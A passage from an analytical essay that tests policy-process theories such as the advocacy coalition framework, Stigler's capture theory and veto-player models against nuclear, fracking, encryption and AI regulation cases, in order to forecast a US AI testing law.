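Fukushima also shows why the same amount of alarm may lead to less regulation of AI than of nuclear power. Almost every country tightened reactor safety within months. This response was much more common than a phase-out, and it is closer to what a testing bill would do. But those countries already had regulators that could inspect plants and order changes. No US agency has that power over AI models, so Congress would have to pass a law first, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*. That took 17 months, even though members had been arguing over the bills for more than a decade. If the campaigners allow the same 24 months as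 in the earlier example, counting from Anthropic's last disclosure, they can't call the summer of 2026 a failed warning shot until September 2028.

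## Do stable coalitions decide the outcome?

The companies and unions that used Chernobyl against nuclear power had opposed it, or competed with it, long before the accident. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith built the advocacy coalition framework around lasting alignments like these. If they are right, what happens to the AI testing bill depends mostly on who is on each side and what they control, and most of the opponents will still be opponents in ten years.

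### Three levels of belief

Sabatier and Weible sort the beliefs of policy specialists into three levels. *Deep core* beliefs are general convictions about human nature, the relative value of liberty and equality, and how far government should intervene in markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and apply them to every subject. *Policy core* beliefs apply throughout one subsystem and concern how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and whether government or the market should deal with it. *Secondary* beliefs are about details, such as a programme's budget or the rules for one locality.

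For the testing bill, a senator's general distrust of regulation is a deep core belief. The view that nobody should release a powerful AI model without an outside test is a policy core belief, and a preference for a 30-day test over a 90-day one is secondary. Beliefs at one level don't always determine beliefs at another. Some conservatives who generally prefer markets support strong government action on water pollution because they think the market fails there. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagree about whether to develop or preserve the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

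Sabatier expected the deeper beliefs to change least, because people filter new evidence through what they already think. People also remember defeats better than victories, so each side comes to see its opponents as stronger and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and his colleagues called this the "devil shift", and it pushes allies closer together and makes compromise harder.

Members of a coalition must share beliefs and also coordinate, either weakly, by exchanging information and adjusting their behaviour to suit one another, or strongly, by carrying out a joint plan. Weible and Nohrstedt report that a subsystem usually contains between one and five coalitions. Coalitions compete using six kinds of resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters who will turn out, money and skilful leaders. A dominant coalition's main resource is legal authority, because its members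 hold the decision-making offices.

### What a major change requires

In the advocacy coalition framework, a change is major if it alters a programme's policy core and minor if it alters only secondary aspects. The original version, in Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), had two hypotheses about major change. The first was that a significant shock from outside the subsystem is "necessary, but not sufficient" to change the policy core. The second was that the policy core "will not be significantly revised as long as" the coalition that created the programme remains in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change.

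Outside shocks include a recession, a swing in public opinion, a new governing party, and decisions made in other subsystems. By 2007 Sabatier and Weible had added two routes to major change, and Weible and Nohrstedt restated the first hypothesis to cover all four:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Outside shock | An event beyond the subsystem's subject or territory shifts resources between coalitions |
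| Shock inside the subsystem | A failure in the policy area itself, for which people can more easily blame those in charge |
| Learning | Members of a coalition revise their beliefs because of experience or evidence |
| Negotiated agreement | Both sides find the status quo unacceptable and have no other venue to turn to |

One major change without an outside shock would have refuted the 1988 hypothesis, but refuting the restated version takes a major change that none of the four routes preceded.

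To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in the five years before any policy change, a researcher would find an outside shock 60% of the time, an inside shock 40%, learning 50% and a negotiated agreement 25%, even if none of them contributed to the change. The original hypothesis would then survive one test by luck 60% of the time. If the four occur independently, all of them are missing in only 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9% of cases, so the restated hypothesis would survive 91% of the time. Over ten changes, the original would survive every test by luck less than 1% of the time, and the restated version about 39%.

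Policy changes that none of the four routes preceded are probably rare in practice too. *Policy Change*, the review of 148 policy processes, found that researchers often reported more than one route in the same case. The added routes may well be real, since accidents and negotiated settlements do change policies. But no outcome could contradict the hypothesis's claim that the routes are not sufficient for change, and each new route leaves fewer outcomes that could contradict its claim that at least one of them is necessary.

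### Sweden after Three Mile Island

Sweden began its nuclear programme in the early 1950s, and at first even environmentalists supported it, as Holmberg and Hedberg (2017) recount in *The Will of the People?*. The Centre Party turned against nuclear power in the 1970s. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 and resigned two years later after a dispute with his coalition partners over reactors. By early 1979 Sweden had six working reactors and six more finished or under construction.

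The two parties that wanted to abandon nuclear power held 103 of the 349 seats in Parliament, so they could not force a referendum. The Social Democrats, the largest party, had built up the programme and opposed a vote, but they changed their minds within days of the Three Mile Island accident.

In *External Shocks and Policy Change* (2005), the Swedish political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt tested whether party leaders made the decision because the accident had taught them something about the risks of reactors or because they were protecting their political interests. Leaders who had learned something should have discussed reactor safety, while leaders worried about an election should have discussed votes and party unity. Using internal government documents and other historical records, Nohrstedt found that political interests explained the decision better than learning did. An election was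 due that September, and a referendum would take the issue out of the campaign.

Nohrstedt describes this result as contrary to what the framework predicts, so the verdict on the motive for the referendum is **mispredicted**. Learning still helped explain how the leaders worked out what their interests were.

It is harder to say which coalition won. In March 1980 voters chose among three options. Two of them allowed all twelve reactors to operate and together won 58%. The third, which would have closed the reactors within ten years, won 39%. Parliament then decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Opponents of nuclear power had a commitment on paper, and the industry had twice as many working reactors by 1985. A researcher who counts the commitment will record a major change, and one who counts reactors will record a victory for the status quo. (In 2010 Parliament voted to allow new reactors.)

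### Sweden after Chernobyl

Chernobyl should have been a much better opportunity for the anti-nuclear coalition. The fallout reached Sweden, and workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The government still decided not to speed up the phase-out. Parliament agreed in 1988 to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but later dropped the plan.

Nohrstedt's dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft* (2007), covers this decision as well as the referendum. It compares three explanations for what governments do after a crisis: pressure from the minority coalition, learning and strategic action. For Chernobyl, Nohrstedt used government documents that had only recently become public, and found that learning and strategic action explained the decision better than pressure from the minority coalition, which could not account for it. This is awkward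 for campaigners, because the framework predicts that a weaker coalition will mobilise after a shock, and mobilising is also the main thing campaigners can control.

Nohrstedt's dissertation also found that the Swedish coalitions remained stable over time, as Sabatier had expected. But the framework leads researchers to expect a narrow subsystem and small coalitions in corporatist countries such as Sweden, where governments bargain with a few large organised interests. The Swedish evidence contradicted this, so the framework **mispredicted** here.

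The hypothesis about shocks is consistent with what followed both accidents. A shock preceded Sweden's 1980 phase-out decision, and a worse shock in 1986 led to little change, which the hypothesis allows because it does not treat shocks as sufficient for change. For the same reason, it would not have helped a Swedish campaigner decide in May 1986 whether to spend heavily over the coming year.

### Do the sides stay the same?

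The stability claim faced a harder test in Japan than in Sweden. Economic officials, electricity companies and the Liberal Democratic Party had long promoted nuclear power together. After the Fukushima accident, the public turned against nuclear power, and the official estimate of its cost rose to one and a half times the 1999 figure. In 2012 the state had to put a trillion yen into the company that owned the plant. Yet the core of the pro-nuclear coalition kept its beliefs. When the Liberal Democrats returned to office, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called a phase-out irresponsible for a country with so few natural resources. In 2014 his cabinet adopted an energy plan that described nuclear power as an important source of electricity, and in August 2015 a reactor restarted under the new safety rules for the first time.

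Four years is less than the decade Sabatier had in mind. The electricity companies also owned the idle reactors, so they would have wanted to restart them whatever they believed. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, *Policy & Politics*, 2026) proposes adding "material beliefs" to the framework to cover such motives. The addition is realistic, but it makes the framework harder to distinguish from Stigler's theory, which would also have predicted that the companies would not change their position.

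Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which extracts gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, is a case where the stability claim doesn't yet apply. A volume published in 2016 used the framework to compare coalitions in seven countries in North America and Europe. In *Advocacy Coalition Politics and Strategies on Hydraulic Fracturing in Sweden*, Nohrstedt and Olofsson describe how fracking went from a non-issue in Sweden in 2011 to a controversy involving hundreds of actors three years later. They call this an emergent subsystem. Coalitions that are three years old can't confirm a claim about decades, but researchers could now check how many of the organisations are still on the same side.

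Among older tests, Weible and Nohrstedt cite some that found stable coalitions and others that found members defecting. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from one another about secondary matters, as Sabatier expected, but also about policy core beliefs, which he did not expect. Most organisations keep most of their positions from one year to the next, so stability is a fairly safe prediction. Still, it held in Sweden, although Sabatier had developed the claim mainly from American cases, and the Swedish coalitions lasted through two nuclear accidents that gave their members good reasons to leave. For established subsystems, the verdict on stability is **predicted**, though the defections show that coalitions are not always stable.

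### When the weaker side wins

A campaigner cannot predict which side will win just from knowing that the coalitions are stable. The framework's main prediction is that a policy will not change while its defenders are "in power", but Sabatier did not define that phrase precisely enough to test the prediction.

British fracking shows why the hypothesis is hard to test. Conservative-led governments promoted shale gas from 2010, but in November 2019 a Conservative government halted fracking in England, after earth tremors at a site near Blackpool and six weeks before a general election. If "in power" refers to the party in government, the hypothesis failed. If it refers to the supporters of shale gas, a defender can reply that they must have lost power within the party, since the policy changed. The same reply would work for any policy change, so on that reading the hypothesis as stated cannot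 fail.

Heinmiller's *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (2023) offers a better definition, based on veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change requires. A coalition that controls even one veto player can block a major change, and change becomes possible once the coalition controls none. For a federal AI testing law, the veto players include the House, the president and any 41 senators prepared to block a vote, so opponents need only one of these to stop the bill.

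This version of the claim is testable only if the researcher establishes before the vote which coalition controls a veto player. If "control" just means that the president vetoes what the coalition dislikes, the claim is true by definition. In early 1979, any reasonable classification would have put Sweden's Social Democrats in the pro-nuclear coalition. They had more than enough seats to stop a referendum, but they let it happen.

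Heinmiller has also tested whether coalitions matter in Canada, where the prime minister and cabinet dominate lawmaking. *Can Advocacy Coalitions Be Difference-Making in Canadian Policy Processes?* compares gun laws made under similar conditions in 1976–77 and 1994–95. Only a gun rights coalition took part in the first process, which produced fairly minor controls. By the second, a gun control coalition had also formed, and Parliament adopted major reforms. The comparison is well chosen because it includes a weak result as well as a strong one. But two cases can't rule out other causes, and Heinmiller knew both outcomes, so the verdict is **explained afterwards**.

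In the nuclear and fracking cases, Sweden's Social Democrats in 1979, Japan's governing Democrats in 2012 and Britain's Conservatives in 2019 all dropped a position within months of an election, while most specialists on both sides kept theirs. The framework leaves out this pattern, which suggests that parties may be the coalition members most likely to change position. But a party changed position in each of these cases, and a proper test would also include parties that faced an election and did not.

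### Persuading opponents

If core beliefs last a decade, a group with two years of funding should spend very little of it trying to convert committed opponents. It would do better to work on legislators who have no settled view and on what Sabatier called policy brokers, who mainly want to limit conflict and reach a reasonable settlement. One of the framework's hypotheses is that technical information can influence policy through brokers even when it changes nobody's mind in the opposing coalition. Researchers have tested this less than most of the framework's other claims about learning.

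AI policy may be an easier field than nuclear power for now, because it's young. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His reversal fits Sabatier's expectation that groups with a cause are more constrained in their positions than groups with a material interest, so a company's support for the testing bill is a less reliable forecast than a campaign group's. But the German munitions study suggests that both kinds of group may be rigid about their own type of motive and more flexible about the other's, so a safety group might do better to discuss liability costs with a company than ethics.

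Opponents who will not give up a core belief may still agree on a detail or a method. *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* (Kukkonen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,410 statements in three national newspapers. The organisations fell into three coalitions according to their beliefs about whether humans cause climate change, whether ecology matters more than the economy and whether government should regulate. Cap and trade, a system in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits, had supporters in more than one coalition. By analogy, a bill that requires developers to report serious incidents might attract people who reject government approval of AI models. But support across coalitions does not guarantee a majority in both chambers of Congress. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, and the Senate never voted on it.

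## Does the organised industry win? Encryption and AI lobbying

Many of the companies that would have had to buy emission permits lobbied against the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. An analyst could have guessed this from the cost of the permits, without knowing anything about the companies' beliefs. Analysts who use interest-group theory make forecasts this way, by working out who loses and who gains from a rule.

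### Stigler's claim

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry can get from the state: money, barriers to new rivals, restrictions on competing products and fixed prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek barriers to entry, because newcomers would otherwise share the other benefits.

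By the same reasoning, a few firms should usually defeat a rule when they bear its costs and its benefits are spread widely.

Stigler tested part of the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, so he expected tighter limits where rail journeys were short. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. Data from 48 states matched all three expectations. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

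Stigler's general claim is much harder to contradict. He accepted that some rules plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he called them exceptions that the same theory explains. If both helpful and harmful rules fit the theory, no rule could contradict the claim as stated. Fifty years later, a reassessment in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

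Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more modest version from the economist Sam Peltzman. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still protect large firms from small ones. For example, an established drug company can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works far more easily than a small innovator can.

### Wilson's table

Wilson doubted capture theory, the idea that regulated firms come to control their regulators. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The table below shows the four kinds of politics he described instead. The first example in each cell comes from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the others are possible placements for encryption and AI.

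| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: telecommunications rules; making AI developers pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole; testing advanced AI models; encryption that the police can open |
| Costs spread widely | Client politics: river and harbour projects; overriding state AI laws | Majoritarian politics: raising welfare payments; paying for AI safety research from general taxes |

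Placing a policy in the table takes judgement. A rule that lets the police open encrypted messages might make everybody a little safer, which would put it under entrepreneurial politics. But the agencies that read the messages are well organised and would gain a great deal. If they count as the main beneficiaries, the rule belongs under interest-group politics, where Wilson expected a fight but did not say who would win. An analyst therefore has to record the placement before the outcome is known.

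Wilson's entrepreneurs help explain laws that Stigler's theory makes unlikely. The political scientist Melnick discusses clean air, which interest-group theory implies legislatures will neglect. Yet Congress passed several strict environmental laws in the 1970s, including a water pollution act in 1972 over President Nixon's veto. The claim that a few firms will defeat a diffuse public **mispredicted** those laws.

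### What happened to 98 issues

Single laws can illustrate either theory, so the choice of cases matters. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose their issues before knowing how they would end. They drew a random sample of lobbying organisations, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to fees for social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years.

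After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27.

The researchers then checked whether the side with more resources got what it wanted. It did so between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on whether they measured resources by campaign donations, lobbying budgets, members, well-placed allies or something else. None of these figures was reliably different from 50%. Predicting that the existing policy would survive, regardless of resources, would have been right on 69% of the issues after two years. The summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change* states that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The claim that the richer side wins therefore **mispredicted** the outcomes.

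One reason is that wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents. Another is that rich and poor groups often work together. When telephone companies campaigned to abolish a 3% tax on calls, they paid for the campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to represent it publicly, but the campaign failed. The two sides were seriously unequal on only 19 of the 98 issues. When the richer side wanted change, policy changed on five of twelve issues, about the same rate as in the whole sample. When the richer side defended the existing policy, the policy survived on six of seven issues. Chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in seven.

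Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how much a resource advantage over opponents helps, other things being equal. The table gives a side's chance of getting its way within two years. "Few" and "many" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of that advantage.

| Side | Few resources | Many resources | White House against it | White House not against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends existing policy | 76% | 94% | 29% | 88% |
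| Wants change | 17% | 32% | 6% | 24% |

Resources help, but opposition from the White House matters much more.

Money may still influence policy despite these findings. Existing policy may already favour an industry because of disputes it won decades ago, and the sample can't include issues that nobody dared to raise. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few top lobbying groups may regularly get their way even if total spending on each side cancels out. Business won nine of eleven issues against labour unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizen groups.

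There is no federal requirement to test AI, so developers who oppose a testing bill start with the advantage of defending existing policy. Developers who want Congress to override state laws do not have this advantage because they are seeking a change.

### The Clipper chip and export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home but could generally export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened what Americans bought.

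In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could combine the halves to decrypt the calls. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the administration hoped that its own purchases would make it the standard.

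Hardly anybody else bought it. In a Time/CNN poll in 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the idea after hearing a description. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the government's access and still use the encryption. In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop systems from which the police could recover keys.

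Software companies wanted the limits removed altogether, as did civil liberties groups, which cited privacy and free speech. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended looser controls in 1996. In 1997 a House committee voted 35 to 16 against an FBI-backed plan to require police access to encryption used within the United States. By 1999 more than 250 of the 435 House members had sponsored a bill to relax the export rules, though it never reached the floor. That May a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing encryption code violated free speech, but the court later agreed to rehear the case.

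The White House gave way in September 1999. From January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single government review.

Nobody seems to have published forecasts based on policy process theories at the time, but we can work out roughly what each theory implied.

| Theory or rule | Clipper, as of 1993 | Export controls, as of 1996 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
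| Interest-group theory | Fails, because technology companies would lose customers | Relaxed, because the same companies bear the cost | Right twice |
| Betting on the existing policy | Fails | Stay | Right once |
| Advocacy coalition framework | Goes ahead, because its supporters hold office | Stay while those supporters hold office | Wrong twice |
| Multiple streams | Reaches the agenda, with a new president and a finished proposal | No clear forecast | Right about the agenda |
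| Punctuated equilibrium | No date or direction | No date or direction | No score |

Clipper's failure is weak evidence that the organised industry wins, since most proposals fail. The end of the export limits is better evidence because the policy had lasted for decades and the president who reversed it had defended it for six years. On export controls, Stigler's claim counts as **predicted**. Wilson's table gives the same forecast only if the analyst places the rule under entrepreneurial politics, and in 1996 there was a good case for placing it elsewhere, so his theory counts as **explained afterwards**.

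### Why the security agencies lost

The alliance combined companies that could point to lost sales and pay for a campaign with civil liberties groups that could credibly say the campaign wasn't only about sales. Baumgartner and colleagues found similar mixed coalitions on many of their 98 issues.

Such an alliance does not always win. In October 1994, three months after the administration began to retreat on Clipper, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could tap them. The FBI got most of what it wanted, but Congress exempted internet services and authorised $500 million to compensate the companies. One of the leading civil liberties groups helped to negotiate the text. The phone companies objected mainly to the cost of the equipment, so compensation could settle their complaint, but the government made no comparable offer to software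 companies that were losing foreign customers.

The agencies were also losing control of the technology. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The year before, campaigners had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, so the compromise on offer no longer protected anyone against a well-funded attacker. These facts would have been reasons to relax the controls even without the companies' lobbying, and one case can't separate the effect of the lobbying from the effect of the technology's spread.

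The FBI used the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, to argue for access to encrypted messages, but the anti-terrorism law of 1996 did not grant it.

### Encryption disputes since 2016

The argument returned after Apple began encrypting iPhones by default. In February 2016 a judge ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI unlock the phone of a gunman who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. Two senators circulated a draft bill that would have compelled such help, but Congress never acted on it.

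A 2016 law already lets British ministers order a company to maintain the ability to hand over readable data. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had used it to demand access to Apple's encrypted cloud backups, including those of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than provide that access. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order, limited to British users.

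The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services to scan for images of child sexual abuse, even in encrypted chats. Member governments argued about the proposal for three years. In November 2025 they agreed on a position without compulsory scanning, leaving the final text to negotiations with the European Parliament.

Companies did better in the United States and the EU, where their opponents needed a new law and many people could block one. Opponents also needed new laws in Australia and Britain, but industry lost there. In December 2018 Australia passed a law that can compel technology companies to help investigators, despite strong objections from the industry, and Britain passed its own over similar objections. A forecaster should therefore consider how many people could block a rule as well as whom it would burden.

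### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate the most powerful AI models. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. This is entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's table. Senator Scott Wiener was a capable entrepreneur for the bill, but there had been no scandal or disaster to rouse the public.

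OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill. Anthropic objected at first. After amendments, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill because of its possible effect on California's economy. Both chambers passed it by large margins in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

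The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributes the veto to immense pressure. Newsom said that the bill singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky. Whatever his motive, he vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so that rate alone would have suggested he would sign. Stigler's claim correctly pointed to a veto, and the verdict is **predicted**. But the companies failed to stop the bill in the legislature, so their success depended on one official. A year later Newsom signed a milder law.

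### The fight over state AI laws

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, looks like a much easier victory for an industry. A few developers would gain from a single set of rules, while the public would bear a burden that most people would barely notice. This is client politics, in which Stigler and Wilson both expect the industry to win, especially if the measure is part of a large bill that few people read.

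Events at first matched the forecast of client politics. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed. Still, an industry in control would not have lost the moratorium, so client politics **mispredicted** the outcome on pre-emption in 2025.

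The costs of pre-emption were less widely spread than they had looked. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties would have lost powers they were using, child-safety groups would have lost state laws they had campaigned for, and Tennessee's musicians would have lost protection against AI imitations of their voices. An analyst could therefore move pre-emption to the interest-group politics cell of Wilson's table, where no side is expected to win automatically. But if analysts can reclassify a policy after the vote, no result can disprove the table.

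The developers were divided too. Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium, while Anthropic's chief executive argued against it in the *New York Times*. A forecaster cannot use Stigler's theory to predict which part of a divided industry will prevail.

Supporters tried again that autumn, with President Trump's backing, to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. When this failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, observed that experts doubted parts of the order were legal. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, founded in 1994 during the fight over Clipper, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption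 since then.

The table compares two simple forecasts, that the large developers will get what most of them want and that nothing will change.

| Decision | "Developers win" | "Nothing changes" |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Right | Right |
| Moratorium in the budget bill, July 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| Pre-emption in the defence bill, late 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Right | Wrong |
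| Pre-emption law in 2026, as of early December | Wrong | Right |

Five decisions is a small sample, and four of them come from the same dispute. The laws that several states passed in 2025 and 2026 would count against the second forecast.

The White House effect has predicted less well here. Baumgartner and colleagues' model gives a policy only a 29% chance of surviving two years when the administration is pushing to change it, so a forecaster using it would have given pre-emption a chance of about 71%. If this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing pre-emption, that forecast will have a squared error of 0.50, compared with about 0.09 for a forecast based only on how often policy changed in the 98 issues they studied.

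### The federal bills of 2026

Supporters of pre-emption have since had to offer something in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk. The requirements vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had left committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

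On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act:

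| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and state courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Company security, loss of control of a model, AI that automates AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. His prediction illustrates how capture could work after a law passes. Researchers could test it by comparing audits under licensed and unlicensed systems.

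Hashim reads the draft as business interests winning out over Anthropic's safety concerns, which is close to Stigler's account. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the text did not include everything the company wanted to see in law. After the criticism, he called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The draft is evidence of what one company would accept, and it will be evidence of capture only if Congress adopts similar terms over the critics' objections.

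Taken literally, Stigler's more specific hypothesis, that a politically powerful industry will seek to keep out new rivals, has so far **mispredicted** AI regulation. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 but then opposed government approval, and the main federal bill puts most of the burden on the largest companies. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that AI companies aren't yet powerful enough to get such barriers. They could also cite Stigler's own observation that politics favours small firms. For example, the smallest refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. But if both replies are accepted, no AI law could contradict the hypothesis.

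In early 2026 Leicht forecast deadlock until the November midterm elections, because Democrats in Congress could get a better deal by waiting. This reasoning did not depend on the industry's strength. The deadlock was **predicted**, though assuming that existing policy would continue would have given the same answer. His next forecast is riskier. He expects that Congress may be able to pass a substantial AI law soon after it meets in January 2027, but that the chance will disappear once the presidential primary campaigns begin, probably late that year.

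## What will the rule say? Institutions, bargaining and modified crops

If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it could resemble the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, or be much weaker than either. An advocacy group that has correctly forecast a policy window still won't know which to expect, because theories of attention explain little about a law's content. Institutional theories try to explain content by who can block a proposal, who drafts it and what existing law contains. Bargaining models calculate an outcome from the positions of the people involved.

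### Veto points and existing law

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal, such as a committee vote, a second chamber or a referendum. The political scientist Ellen Immergut used the idea in the early 1990s to explain why doctors defeated national health insurance in some European countries and not in others. Swiss doctors could help to force a referendum on a new law, so threatening one was often enough to get their way. Swedish doctors had no similar way to block a law once the cabinet had a majority in Parliament.

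George Tsebelis made the idea more exact by asking which rules every veto player would prefer to the status quo. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, the existing rule is at 2, and three bodies with preferred rules at 4, 6 and 9 must all agree to any change. The first body will accept anything from 2 to 6, the second anything from 2 to 10, and the third anything stricter than 2, so the new rule must fall between 2 and 6. A fourth body at 5 changes nothing, because it accepts everything the first one does. A fourth body at 3 narrows the range to between 2 and 4, and one at 1 blocks any tightening. The position of the most reluctant body therefore matters more than the number of bodies. An adopted rule outside the range would refute the forecast.

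Veto points protect whatever happens when nobody acts. AI developers don't currently need a licence to release a model, so the veto points in Congress help them. If they did need one, each point at which it could be refused would help their critics.

Existing law also affects the content of a rule. An agency with authority over a related subject can stretch an old statute to cover a new technology without the legislature's agreement. If no statute is suitable, a new law is needed, and the department that drafts it chooses much of what other departments will argue about.

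### The compromise model

The simplest bargaining model predicts that the outcome will be a weighted average of the participants' positions, each placed on a scale from 0 to 100. The weights depend on each participant's capability (power, such as votes) and salience (how much the participant cares, from 0 to 1).

Predicted outcome = sum of (position × capability × salience) ÷ sum of (capability × salience)

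| Participant | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight | Position × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 320 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 500 |
| Total | | | | 18 | 820 |

The prediction is 820 ÷ 18, or about 46. C has half of A's capability but cares twice as much, so the two have equal weight.

Models of formal procedure can give very different predictions for the same three participants. Suppose the existing policy is 0, C makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and two votes out of three are enough to pass it. B will accept anything up to 80, so C proposes 80. If all three must agree, A blocks every change and the policy stays at 0. The compromise formula gives 46 in both cases unless the voting rule alters the capabilities.

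### A contest on 162 issues

Bueno de Mesquita (2004), in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, called comparative tests of predictive accuracy exceptionally rare in political science. He was commenting on a project that led to *The European Union Decides* (2006), the closest thing the field has to a forecasting contest.

The project's researchers took 66 proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive, on subjects such as tobacco labels and student exchanges, and found 162 issues on which the participants disagreed. For each issue, experts placed the fifteen member governments, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale, estimated how much the issue mattered to each, and marked where the final decision fell. Each team of modellers then tried to predict the decisions from the same data.

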